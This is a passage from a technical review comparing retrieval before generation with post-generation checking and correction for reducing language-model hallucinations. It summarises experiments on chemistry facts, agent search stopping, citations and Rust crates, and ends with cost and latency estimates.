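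Self-RAG (Asai et al., 2024) trains a model to decide when to search. The model writes special tokens that trigger a search, and others that grade whether a passage is relevant and supports the text. This lets it skip unnecessary searches and compare what it has written with the evidence, which a fixed search at the start does not allow. But its judgement can still be wrong. Roh and Han (2026) argue in *HALT* that a model can be confident when it has found only part of the evidence it needs.

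### Agents that search, draft and check

Current search agents, a form of agentic RAG, combine these steps in a loop. *SoK*, a survey of such systems (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), describes a working memory that stores the results of each step and that the agent uses to choose the next one. An agent can therefore search before it reaches a conclusion, draft the conclusion, and search again to check it. However, a false conclusion enters the same memory as the retrieved documents, and the survey lists the spread of hallucinations through the loop as a major risk.

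An agent also has to decide when it has enough evidence. Roh and Han's system, HALT, gives this decision to a separate verifier. Before the search begins, HALT receives a list of the facts the answer requires. For "Where was the designer of the Carrow Point lighthouse born?", the list would contain the designer's identity and birthplace. After each search, the verifier compares the new sentences with the list. The search stops once the evidence supports every item.

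The two versions of HALT get the list from different sources. In the practical version, here called HALT-gen, a small language model writes the list from the question alone. HALT-gold uses the benchmark's notes on which facts the answer needs. A deployed system has no such notes, so HALT-gold only shows how much time a nearly perfect list could save.

Roh and Han tested both with a small search agent, Qwen2.5-3B, on HotpotQA. The times and search counts below are averages over 100 questions, and the accuracy figures come from separate runs on 1,000.

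| Version | Time per question | Searches | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without HALT | 47.4 s | 5.8 | 30.6% |
| HALT-gen | 40.6 s | 4.8 | 30.5% |
| HALT-gold | 30.9 s | 3.5 | 29.7% |

HALT-gen cut the time by 14% with almost no change in accuracy. The 95% range for the change runs from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.1, which is within the two-point loss Roh and Han had set as acceptable. HALT-gold cut the time by 35%, but its range extends to a loss of 2.6 points, so the test did not show that its accuracy stayed within that limit.

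A much simpler rule, stopping every search after three rounds, gave 29.4% correct answers, about one point below HALT-gen, with far fewer searches. FLARE searched even less, but its accuracy on HotpotQA was 6.3 points lower than the full agent's. Low confidence alone was a poor guide to how much evidence these questions needed.

HALT's time savings may not carry over to the open web. In the main test, the agent searched a small collection that always contained the necessary passages. When it searched all of Wikipedia instead, even HALT-gold stopped early on only 6.4% of questions and cut the number of searches by 4%. But when it did stop early, 39% of the answers were right, compared with 11% overall. The verifier could therefore help identify which answers to trust.

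HALT may be more useful for making an agent keep searching. A larger agent, Qwen2.5-7B, stopped on its own, but on 51% of HotpotQA questions it did so before the verifier had found support for every item on the gold list. Roh and Han made the agent continue on questions that the verifier flagged as incomplete. With lists generated from the questions, this raised accuracy by 7.1 points across all HotpotQA questions and by 2.8 and 3.6 points on two other question sets.

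### Before or after what?

In these systems, whether a check comes before or after generation depends on the unit of text. FLARE drafts a sentence, retrieves a document, and uses it to correct that sentence before drafting the next. The corrected sentence then helps prevent errors in the rest of the answer. An agent does something similar when it checks an intermediate conclusion that the user never sees.

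For systems like these, the benefit of checking during writing depends on how much text already relies on a claim when the evidence arrives. If the answer is only a birthday, no later text can build on an error, so checking during writing has little advantage over checking at the end. In a long biography, a wrong birthplace can affect the account of the person's childhood, schooling and first job, so correcting it early can prevent several errors.

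A final check can still find problems that a sentence-by-sentence system missed, such as two different opening dates for the same lighthouse. It can also compare the conclusion with evidence found late in the search. Checks made during writing can use either the model's own knowledge or outside information. Varshney and colleagues describe a version of their system in which the model answers the checking questions from memory. This version checks at the same point as the one with web search but adds no new evidence.

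## Which approach does better when both are tested on the same task?

Neither approach does better on every task. In the most thorough comparison so far, on chemistry questions, supplying evidence beforehand did better on two important kinds of fact when the system had the right record. Correcting afterwards changed fewer answers but left errors that the checker failed to flag. A second pass without outside evidence helped very little. Other studies compare prevention and correction methods that differ in more than timing, such as one getting an extra search.

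### Seven conditions on the same chemistry prompts

Polat and colleagues gave 528 prompts to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and two open-weight models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, and ran each condition three times. The prompts asked for facts such as molecular formulas, formation energies and space groups (the symmetry classes of crystals). With no intervention, the models got none of the formulas wrong for the best-known compounds and 58% wrong for the most recently reported ones.

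The conditions were:

- Baseline: the model answers once, with no help.
- Self-critique: the model criticises and rewrites its answer without tools.
- Chain-of-Verification: the model answers its own questions about the draft before revising it.
- Conversational RAG: the prompt contains the correct reference facts, and the model answers freely.
- Constrained RAG: the prompt contains the same facts and tells the model to restate the reference value as its final answer.
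- Gated correction: software checks the draft, and the model gets a reference value and tries again only if a check fails.
- Best-of-eight: the system samples eight answers and selects one.

The checking software first tests whether a formula is well formed, which takes the least computation. It then looks up the compound in PubChem, a public database of molecules, and if necessary consults tables of measured or calculated properties. The table shows error given commitment for the baseline and the three methods that revise a draft.

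| Condition | Formulas | Formation energies | Space groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.7% | 31.3% | 5.8% |
| Self-critique | within 1 point of baseline | 38% | within 1 point of baseline |
| Chain-of-Verification | 18.8% | 29.5% | 6.0% |
| Gated correction | 4% | 24% | no significant change |

Polat's group concludes that neither of the tool-free methods helped on any type of claim, and treats Chain-of-Verification's three-point drop on formulas as essentially no change. On formation energies, self-critique corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong. Some of this apparent harm may come from the grading software, which misread one kind of minus sign. The Chain-of-Verification figure for formation energies accounts for this error, but the self-critique figure doesn't.

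The improvement on formulas came almost entirely from the two open models.

| Model | Formula errors, baseline | Formula errors, gated correction | Net answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% | 23 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% | 58 |

In an extra test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model, got 50% of its formulas wrong, and gated correction left that rate unchanged, so open weights were not the reason. The checker flagged almost none of the errors because it couldn't read the subscript characters in the model's formulas.

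### Why detection limits correction

Polat and colleagues derive a formula for what gated correction can achieve. Let *e*₀ be the error rate before correction, among claims to which the model commits itself both before and after. The other rates are:

- *d*, detection recall: the share of wrong claims that the checker flags
- *r*, repair success: the share of flagged wrong claims that become right
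- *f*, the false-flag rate: the share of right claims that the checker flags
- *b*, the break rate: the share of falsely flagged claims that become wrong

A wrong claim becomes right only if the checker flags it and the model then repairs it, which has probability *d* × *r*. A right claim becomes wrong only if the checker flags it and the model then breaks it, which has probability *f* × *b*. Adding the errors that remain to the errors that correction introduces gives

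*e*₁ = *e*₀(1 − *d* × *r*) + (1 − *e*₀) × *f* × *b*.

This is the earlier formula for revision, with the recovery rate split into *d* × *r* and the harm rate into *f* × *b*.

For formulas, the initial error rate (*e*₀) was 0.22, the share of errors detected (*d*) was 0.82, and the share of detected errors repaired (*r*) was 0.97. Out of 1,000 formulas, 220 would be wrong. The checker would flag about 180 of them and the model would repair about 175, leaving 45 errors, or 4.5%. The observed rate was about 4%, but the calculation leaves out the harm term. Perfect repair would have lowered the calculated rate only to 4.0%, while perfect detection would have lowered it to 0.7%.

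Detection was much worse on formation energies. The checker flagged only 19% of the errors, so even perfect repair would have left an error rate of about 25%. Qwen3-235B had the highest error rate, with 59% of its formation energies wrong, but the checker flagged none of the 57 errors counted for it.

The identity assumes that claims change only if the checker flags them, but the experiment did not ensure this. The baseline answers came from one run, whereas gated correction started from new drafts and used the majority result of three runs. On formation energies, 45 wrong answers became right and 18 right ones became wrong. At the measured rates, flagging and repair would explain no more than about 21 of the 45, so much of the apparent correction may come from answers varying between runs. The problem is smaller for formulas, where 86 wrong answers became right, compared with about 78 expected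 from those rates, and only 6 right answers became wrong.

Nearly half of the checker's flags on baseline answers were false, but the false flags did little harm to formulas. This is probably because the model received a correct reference value, which agreed with its original answer. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, one model misread the evidence and wrongly flagged 75 correct claims, and another model's rewrites turned 15 of them (20%) into errors. That checker also missed most of the known errors in any one run, so better rewriting alone could not have removed them.

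Masimov and colleagues did not test a version that searched before writing, as RAG does. They argue that when a model writes from retrieved documents, it is hard to tell whether an error came from the search or the writing. Checking each claim afterward produces a record of the verdict, the passage and the change. That record helps people audit the system, but it doesn't show that the answers are better than RAG's.

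### Did gated correction beat RAG?

For formulas, Polat and colleagues report an intention-to-treat error of 25% for gated correction and 43% for conversational RAG, and conclude that gated correction is better for deployment. But both figures consist mostly of answers that the software couldn't score. Gated correction left 22% unscored, and about 4% of the rest were wrong. Conversational RAG left 42% unscored, although most of those replies contained the right formula.

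The ranking reversed in a supplementary test. Polat's group replaced the prepared facts with live retrieval, which looked up each compound in PubChem when the question arrived and found all 141. Error given commitment was 0.2%. The software could not score a formula in 4.8% of answers, and counting those as errors gives an intention-to-treat error of about 5%. The group does not explain why models stated a readable formula so much more often with the live results than with the prepared facts.

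The table compares intention-to-treat errors. The rates for the baseline and live retrieval are calculated from the reported commitment and error rates.

| Condition | Formulas | Formation energies |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37% | 37% |
| Conversational RAG, correct facts supplied | 43% | 25% |
| RAG with live retrieval | 5% | 71% |
| Gated correction | 25% | 33% |

Live retrieval failed on formation energies because it found a value for only 23 of 101 substances. The system found no formula for some names. For others, it found the right formula, but the database returned the most stable crystal form instead of the one in the question. For example, when asked about rutile, a form of titanium dioxide, the system retrieved the space group of a different form. Without usable facts, models often declined to answer.

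But this failure doesn't show that checking afterwards is better. The checker in gated correction used records for the particular crystal form named in the question, and a RAG system with access to those records could have put them in the prompt. When the researchers gave the model the correct formation energy and told it to restate that value, the intention-to-treat error was 1%, compared with 33% for gated correction. This method, constrained RAG, didn't depend on detecting an error first.

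When the right record was available, supplying it before generation led to a lower error rate than correcting the answer afterward, for both formulas and formation energies. This result doesn't extend to space groups, where conversational RAG increased intention-to-treat error because the models gave definite answers less often.

Best-of-eight used no reference data, yet its intention-to-treat error on formation energies was 22%, lower than that of gated correction. But it needed far more model calls than the other methods, according to the cost estimates.

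| Condition | Model calls per answer | Reference data supplied, per 100 answers | Estimated cost of 6,336 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0 | $26 |
| RAG, either version | 1 | 100 | $26 |
| Gated correction | 1.75 | 17 | $46 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 0 | $79 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 4 | 0 | about $106 |
| Best-of-eight | 8 | 0 | $212 |

Polat and colleagues estimated these costs by multiplying the price of a baseline answer by the number of calls, and the Chain-of-Verification figure was calculated the same way. The estimates therefore omit any database charges and the cost of the extra text in RAG's prompts.

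The group reports that gated correction needed 3.2 times fewer retrievals than RAG on formulas. That count includes only cases in which the system gave the model reference data. The checker also used databases or tables to judge about 59% of the claims it could check, so the reduction in database queries is smaller than 3.2-fold.

### When correcting a fact doesn't correct the answer

Polat and colleagues gave the models 52 tasks that required a conclusion based on the fact being checked, such as calculating a compound's molar mass from its formula. Gated correction did not improve the accuracy of the final answers, which was 83% at baseline and 80% with correction. The difference was not significant.

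In an audit of 205 flags, 203 concerned facts that the final answer didn't need. Correction fixed only 28% of the errors that had carried over into final answers, and rewriting made 8% of the correct answers wrong. When the researchers also checked the final quantity, such as the molar mass, accuracy rose to 90%. Most of that gain came from Qwen3-235B, which went from 73% to 100%.

A correction system also needs reference data of the same kind as the answers it checks. One test checked answers about band gaps, the energies that determine how well materials conduct electricity. The database held calculated values, which tend to be 1–2 electronvolts below experimental ones. A simple comparison flagged 116 answers as wrong, but 107 were correct experimental values. Rewriting those to match the database would have made them worse. Searching the database before generation, as RAG does, would not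 solve the problem, because it could put the same calculated values in the prompt.

Polat's group also tried gated correction outside chemistry. On the half-lives of 63 isotopes, accuracy rose from 81% to 91%, and the error rate among answers the model committed to fell from 11.3% to zero. The largest gain was on rare, very heavy isotopes, where accuracy rose from 44% to 76%. These gains show that the method can transfer to another field with good reference data, but there was no RAG result to compare it with.

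On 35 physical constants, the models were already 95.0% accurate overall, so correction had little to fix and raised accuracy only to 95.7%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy from 100% to 97% and GPT-5.5's from 100% to 94% by flagging correct answers as wrong. Both losses disappeared after the researchers fixed a reference value that followed an old convention and added a gate to block doubtful corrections. The gate blocked nothing, so the improvement came from fixing the reference value.

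### A completeness check after RAG

Systems can retrieve evidence first and still check the draft. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested four additions to a RAG system at United Nations University, switching them on and off in all 16 combinations:

- Section expansion retrieves neighbouring passages under the same heading.
- Agentic search splits the question into as many as four smaller questions and searches for each one.
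- Table-of-contents retrieval matches the question to section headings and loads whole pages.
- A completeness check lists the pieces of information that the question asks for and looks for them in the draft. If too much is missing, the system searches again and the model writes a new answer.

Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and grok-4.3, answered 24 questions about five long public documents, including the EU's data protection law and its AI Act. Claude Opus 4.6 compared each answer with a reference and rated its accuracy, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5. The overall score is the average of the three ratings.

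| Additions to RAG | Accuracy | Completeness | Overall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.77 | 3.30 | 3.60 | 78 s |
| Table-of-contents retrieval | 3.96 | 3.69 | 3.90 | 107 s |
| Agentic search and table of contents | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 | 95 s |
| All three search additions | 4.04 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 103 s |
| Completeness check alone | 4.19 | 4.21 | 4.31 | 169 s |
| All four additions | 4.21 | 4.25 | 4.35 | 175 s |

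The check alone scored 4.31, and the best combination without it scored 4.11. But that gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and two combinations that included the check scored below 4.11. The averages across all combinations are better evidence. The check raised the average score by 0.39, from 3.85 to 4.24, while table-of-contents retrieval raised it by 0.18. Two other language models gave lower scores overall but reproduced this ranking.

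Chong concludes that verifying answers matters more than improving retrieval, but the experiment doesn't isolate verification. Every configuration, including the baseline, searches before writing, and the check can trigger another search. The extra passages from that second search may explain much of the improvement, and the system might have done as well if it had found them in the first search.

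The completeness check added 0.51 points when table-of-contents retrieval was off, but 0.27 when it was on. With this retrieval on, the system also searched again less often in three of the four pairs of configurations that differed only in retrieval method. Better initial evidence may have left fewer gaps for the check to find, so the benefits of the two methods may overlap. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between the gains shrank when the other language models did the scoring and could be due to chance.

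These scores measure answer quality, not hallucination. An answer that names three of four required procurement methods loses points for completeness even if everything in it is true. On average, the check improved completeness by 0.47 points and accuracy by 0.25. It may have removed some false statements, but the ratings don't show how many. The checking prompt targets missing information, so an invented detail could make the answer seem complete.

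The benefit was also larger on questions that asked for exhaustive lists (0.65 points) than on simple ones (0.09), where table-of-contents retrieval added 0.33. Testing only simple questions would have reversed the ranking of the two methods.

Checks for false statements can remove many more answers. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (2025) compares RAG with and without extra checks in a system that answers questions about images. The best-scoring version was wrong far less often than plain RAG, but answered only about one question in six.

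| Outcome | Plain RAG | Best-scoring version with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 27.9% | 14.4% |
| Wrong | 62.5% | 2.9% |
| Unanswered | 9.6% | 82.7% |
| Error given commitment | 69% | 17% |
| Intention-to-treat error | 72% | 86% |

The benchmark adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. The checks raised the score from −34.6 to 11.5 per 100 questions. But a system that never answered would score zero, so most of the improvement came from not answering. The checks are worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.23 times the benefit of a right one.

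### Rules before writing and review afterwards

Rules in a prompt can also prevent errors, even though they add no evidence. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on UML class diagrams. These software plans show the types of object in a program, their properties and the relations between them. The models had the requirements in their prompts, so an invented relation was a failure of faithfulness.

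The researchers sorted errors by DeepSeek-R1 into 11 types and turned these into instructions. Three models based on Qwen3 then produced diagrams for 13 sets of requirements under three conditions:

1. A plain instruction to create the diagram.
2. Added rules, such as quoting the requirements to justify each class and not inventing details about relations.
3. The same rules, followed by a review in which the model compared the diagram's code with its reasoning and corrected differences.

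The scores below are F1, which falls both when a diagram contains invented elements and when it omits required ones.

| Model | Plain instruction | Rules | Rules and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 78.8 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5 | 89.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.6 | 86.1 | 86.9 |

The rules raised the average score by 4.0 points. With the review added, the gain over the baseline was 3.5 points. The review was tested only after the rules had removed some errors, so its effect on the original drafts is unknown.

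Rahmanian and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to timing, because the rules and the review also targeted different errors. The rules concerned the requirements and the model's reasoning, while the review compared the reasoning with the code. If the model invented a relation in its reasoning and copied it into the code, the review would find no mismatch.

Mismatches between reasoning and code made up 48% of DeepSeek-R1's errors in the hand-labelled set, but only 6% of those by the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A review aimed at these mismatches would therefore have had much less to correct in the newer model. A review that instead compared each part of the diagram directly with the requirements might also give a different result.

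Both approaches can also fail on a task where errors can be detected exactly. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) studied code in Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. Their dataset contained 2,794 coding tasks, and the models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. They found that neither RAG nor self-refinement effectively reduced the number of invented crates.

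Checking whether a Rust crate exists is much easier than checking most facts. Zheng and colleagues built a list from the official registry, the crates supplied with Rust, and alternative names in project files, then checked the generated code against it. Developers could use a similar list to flag names before running the code, much like the detection step in Polat's system. A match would show only that a crate exists, not that it does what the program needs.

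### Citations during or after writing

A system can cite sources as it writes or add citations to a finished draft. Neither method necessarily changes the claims, so tests that compare them measure how well the system finds and assigns sources more directly than they measure whether it corrects false statements.

The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) reports that most attribution methods using outside sources (58%) retrieve them before writing, while 18% do so afterwards and 4% during writing. In the remaining 20%, the sources come with the task. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes the usual trade-off between citing during writing, which takes one pass but depends on the model following the required format, and tracing sources afterwards, which needs more computation but works with models that have no special training.

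*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B for most methods. Its most comparable conditions both used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It measured citation correctness, which combines the share of citations that are correct with the share of reference citations found, and coverage, which is the share of reference citations present in the response.

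| Dataset | Correctness during / after | Coverage during / after | Seconds during / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, general questions | 32% / 34% | 34% / 62% | 6.5 / 9.1 |
| LongBench-Cite, long documents | 17% / 9% | 58% / 78% | 5.5 / 5.8 |
| REASONS, scientific papers | 28% / 27% | 80% / 81% | 4.1 / 10.1 |
| FEVER, fact-checking | 77% / 67% | 70% / 75% | 3.0 / 2.8 |

Citing after writing gave higher coverage on all four datasets, though by only one point on REASONS. Citing during writing was more correct on three of the four, and faster on three. These differences don't support a general preference for either timing. Coverage is also hard to interpret because it is defined almost the same way as recall, the share of reference citations found, yet one method on FEVER had 88% recall and 27% coverage.

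Saxena and colleagues recommend starting with methods that add citations after generation for high-stakes work. In their human evaluation, all claims had adequate support in 78% of answers with citations added after generation and 69% of answers with citations written during it. The rates of invented citations were 37% and 41%, respectively. But these averages combine methods with and without retrieval, and some methods were tested on only some of the datasets. The nine-point difference in support could therefore come from the methods or questions as well as the timing.

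The prompts also make the difference in timing between the two methods less clear. One sample prompt for "post-hoc" citation instructs the model to answer and then insert citations in the same reply. A stricter test would keep the answer unchanged and give both methods the same sources.

Saxena's group concludes that retrieval matters more than timing. On FEVER, adding retrieval raised the correctness of citations written during generation from 27% to 77%. But on ALCE, citations added after generation scored 88% without retrieval and only 34% with it, which conflicts with the general claim. The version without retrieval also had perfect precision, meaning every citation it gave counted as correct. That is implausible for a small model citing sources from memory, and may indicate a problem with the prompt or the grading.

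## What does each approach cost?

At December 2026 prices, a second pass without evidence and a single search before answering each cost roughly two cents for a long answer. Checking every claim separately costs about 39 cents. Methods that revise a draft also keep the user waiting longer, because the system can't safely show a draft it may change. Human review and lost answers can easily cost more than any of these.

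### What goes into the bill

Providers charge separately for the text a model reads (input tokens) and the text it writes (output tokens). OpenAI publishes the calculation as a sum, with each kind of token multiplied by its own rate. With searches added, the cost of an answer is

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + searches × price per search.

The waiting time depends on a fourth quantity, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. If several calls run at once, only the slowest adds to the wait.

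Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens and $10 per 1,000 web searches. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same rates for GPT-6.2 Sol. At these rates, which the example below uses, an output token costs as much as five input tokens, and a search costs as much as 1,000 output tokens.

### Five ways to answer one question

Suppose a user asks a 200-token question and the answer takes 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

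- Each search returns 4,000 tokens of evidence. The system searches with the question or claim as it stands, so writing queries costs nothing.
- Instructions take no tokens, the model does no separate reasoning, and no discounts apply.
- In self-refinement, the model reads the question and draft, writes a 200-token critique, and then rewrites the answer from all three.
- In Chain-of-Verification, the model reads the question and draft and writes five 20-token questions. It answers each in a separate call with 40 tokens, then rewrites the draft with the questions and answers in its prompt.
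- In claim-by-claim checking, the model reads the question and draft and lists 20 claims of 25 tokens each. Every claim gets its own search and a 30-token verdict. The model then rewrites the draft from the question, claims and verdicts, without rereading the evidence.

| Method | Model calls | Searches | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 0 | 200 | 600 | $6.40 |
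| RAG | 1 | 1 | 4,200 | 600 | $24.40 |
| Self-refinement, one round | 3 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,400 | $18.00 |
| Chain-of-Verification, five questions | 8 | 0 | 2,200 | 1,500 | $19.40 |
| Claim-by-claim checking | 23 | 20 | 83,400 | 2,300 | $389.80 |

The number of calls is a poor predictor of cost. Chain-of-Verification makes eight calls but costs only three times as much as a direct answer, because five of the calls are very short. RAG makes one call but costs nearly four times as much as a direct answer, because of the search fee and the evidence added to the prompt.

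RAG costs even more when the model controls the search. Anthropic counts earlier search results as input again each time the model continues, including in later turns of the conversation. An agent that runs five searches before answering would read 61,200 input tokens in total, and 1,000 such answers would cost about $178.

### Calls, money and waiting time

The waiting times in this section are estimates for a model that takes one second to start each reply and then writes 100 tokens per second, with one-second searches and independent calls run in parallel. These speeds are round numbers, not measurements.

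| Method | Steps in sequence | User sees the first word after | Answer complete after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 1 s | 7 s |
| RAG | 2 | 2 s | 8 s |
| Self-refinement | 3 | 11 s | 17 s |
| Chain-of-Verification | 4 | 11 s | 17 s |
| Claim-by-claim checking | 5 | 16 s | 22 s |

Claim-by-claim checking costs 16 times as much as RAG but takes less than three times as long, because the system runs all 20 searches at once, then all 20 checks at once. If it handled the claims one at a time, the first word would appear after about a minute.

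The two approaches differ more clearly in the wait for the first word than in total time. A chatbot normally shows its answer as it writes, so a RAG user can start reading after two seconds. A system that revises has to hold back the whole draft, because a user who sees it early may copy a wrong dose or date before the correction appears. Real systems can be much slower than this example. In Chong's experiment, adding the completeness check raised the average time from 78 to 169 seconds.

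Caching lowers the cost when many calls start with the same text. The provider stores a processed form of that text, and later calls reuse it. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text for five minutes with Sonnet 5.5 costs $2.50 per million tokens, and reusing it costs $0.10 instead of the usual $2.

If the system checks all 20 claims against the same 4,000 tokens, it needs only one search, and 1,000 answers would cost about $200 without caching or about $57 with it. But the cached text becomes available only when the first response starts, so the system has to send one check and wait for that response to start before sending the other 19. Caching doesn't make the short questions in Chain-of-Verification cheaper, because Anthropic doesn't cache text under 512 tokens with this model.

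Developers can also pay less for slower replies or more for faster ones. Anthropic halves its token prices for work that doesn't need an immediate reply, and charges double for a fast mode that lets some larger models write up to 2.5 times as quickly. The discount suits post-hoc correction of text that nobody is waiting for, such as an archive of articles, but it doesn't help someone in the middle of a conversation.

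### What claim checkers use in practice

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, measured how many calls and tokens automatic checkers need for answers averaging 465 words, about the length of the one in the example. VeriScore splits an answer into claims and searches for each one. FastFact first has the model judge claims without searching, then searches only for those where the model's confidence is low. ElementCheck, the group's own system, checks whole sentences and checks their parts separately only when the structure is complicated.

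The table gives averages per answer with GPT-5.1. The last column applies the example's token prices and leaves out search fees.

| Checker | Model calls | Units checked | Input tokens | Output tokens | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 71 | 53 | 46,000 | 7,200 | $0.16 |
| FastFact | 37 | 6 | 29,100 | 2,200 | $0.08 |
| ElementCheck | 33 | 25 | 30,100 | 5,400 | $0.11 |

These figures cover only checking, so correction adds the cost of the draft and the rewrite. By comparison, the worked example's 23 calls seem low. Its 4,000 tokens of evidence per claim seem high, since VeriScore used under 900 input tokens per claim. Cutting the evidence to 800 tokens per claim would lower the example's cost from $390 to about $262 per 1,000 answers, including $200 in search fees.

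SAFE was the most expensive checker in a separate comparison that used the older GPT-4o-mini. For each answer, it made 125 calls and 94 searches and generated 23,000 tokens, dozens of times the length of the answer itself.

Spending more did not reliably make verdicts more accurate. When Wang and colleagues doubled the number of search results from 10 to 20 in one version of their system, balanced accuracy fell from 70% to 67%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported sentences that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. Giving only complicated sentences a second, closer check cut the share of sentences checked twice from 59% to 21%, and balanced accuracy rose slightly, to 71%. With GPT-5.1, all three checkers in the table averaged only 63–65% across three test sets, so a developer could pay for dozens of calls per answer and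 still get many wrong verdicts.

### Checking whole documents in milliseconds

A small classifier can check an answer much faster than a language model that writes out its verdicts. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) describe one they built into a working RAG system. It reads the retrieved document, the question and the answer in one pass and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. It can handle 32,000 tokens, whereas many such classifiers are limited to about 8,000, too few to cover a long contract or report.

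The classifier processed inputs in groups of eight, taking an average of 11 milliseconds per input at 8,000 tokens, 32 at 16,000 and 63 at 24,000. The actual wait is longer than these averages because a full group of 24,000-token inputs takes about half a second to finish. A single 24,000-token input processed alone took about 67 milliseconds. Both delays are short compared with the seconds a model needs to write an answer.

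Reading the whole document also greatly improved detection. On 337 test answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens, the long-context classifier had a detection recall of 0.55, compared with 0.06 for a classifier limited to 8,000 tokens, which had to truncate 95% of the documents. But the long-context classifier still missed nearly half of the hallucinations, and the reported scores imply that more than half of its flags were false alarms. The main obstacle to checking long documents is therefore now accuracy rather than speed. Removing the errors would also require a rewriting step or some other response to a flag.

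### When a gate saves money

Gated correction pays for evidence only when a check flags the draft. Let *R* be the amount that retrieval adds to the cost of a direct answer, *k* the cost of the check, *F* the cost of searching and rewriting after a flag, and *q* the share of answers flagged. Gating is cheaper than retrieving every time if *k* + *qF* < *R*, or

*q* < (*R* − *k*) / *F*.

In the worked example, *R* is $0.018, made up of $0.010 for the search and $0.008 for reading the evidence. *F* is $0.0256, because the model also has to reread the question and the draft, then rewrite the answer. The table gives the highest share of flagged answers at which a gate still saves money. The last column covers a company that searches its own documents without paying a fee per search.

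| How the gate checks the draft | Cost of the check | Break-even, paid search | Break-even, free search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software rule | about $0 | 70% | 51% |
| One model call with a 50-token verdict | $0.0021 | 62% | 38% |
| Comparison with two more full answers | $0.0128 | 20% | never cheaper |
| Comparison with ten more full answers | $0.064 | never cheaper | never cheaper |

Sampling methods such as semantic entropy are therefore expensive gates for long answers. Gating also isn't worthwhile when the evidence is cheap. If every question draws on the same 4,000-token handbook and the handbook is already cached, including it adds only $0.0004, about a fifth of the price of the short model check.

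The share of drafts flagged depends on the checker as well as the model. If 20% of drafts contain an error and the checker flags 80% of those and 10% of the correct ones, it flags 24% of all drafts. At that rate, 1,000 answers would cost about $15 with the short model check, compared with $24 for RAG.

In this case, the gate saves less than $10 but lets 40 wrong answers through. If retrieval would have prevented all 40, retrieving every time is worth the extra money as long as preventing a wrong answer is worth more than about 24 cents. A gate can still be the better choice where unneeded documents make answers worse, which Mishra and colleagues note can happen. It doesn't make the system faster for the user, who has to wait for the draft and the check even when nothing is wrong.

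### Cost per error removed

A low price is no advantage if the method doesn't remove errors. A more useful measure is

cost per error removed = extra cost / (errors without the method − errors with it).

The denominator is a net figure, so an answer that revision spoils cancels one that it repairs.

Web search cut gpt-5-thinking's wrong answers on SimpleQA from 40% to at most 5%, or by about 350 per 1,000 questions. If the model needed only one search per question, which adds $18 per 1,000 answers in the example, each error removed would cost about five cents. The model probably searched more than once, but even ten times the extra cost would be about 50 cents per error removed.

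One round of self-refinement adds $11.60 per 1,000 answers. If it repairs ten answers and spoils ten others, it has removed no errors overall. The cost per error removed is then $11.60 divided by zero, which has no finite value however cheap the method is. If revision spoils more answers than it corrects, as self-critique did on Polat's formation energies, the cost per error removed is negative, which means the user paid for extra errors rather than saved money.

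When a system already uses one method, the relevant cost of adding a second is the cost per additional error it removes. Suppose RAG removes 120 errors per 1,000 answers for $18, and claim-by-claim checking then removes another 20 for $383. The checking costs about $19 per error removed, even though the two methods together average about $2.90.

Comparing methods at equal budgets prevents one from looking better only because it used more tokens. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) compared two systems this way on 1,000 questions about financial reports. They set 14 token budgets, counting each input token as about a sixth of an output token to match the prices of GPT-5.4 mini. One system retrieved evidence and answered in a single call. The other planned its searches, wrote one or more candidate answers, and used software to check citations, units and arithmetic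 without access to the right answers.

| Budget, in output-token equivalents | Single call | Planning and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% right | 0.1% right |
| 1,500 | 20.6% right | 24% right |
| 42,000 | about 40% right | about 44% right |

At the lowest of these budgets, planning used up the tokens that the second system needed for its answer. At 1,500 tokens and above, the second system stayed 3 to 5 points ahead. The gain may come from better searches as much as from checking, because the second system added both. The single-call system also couldn't make full use of a large budget, since it could only read more evidence, not make a second attempt.

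### Costs outside the model calls

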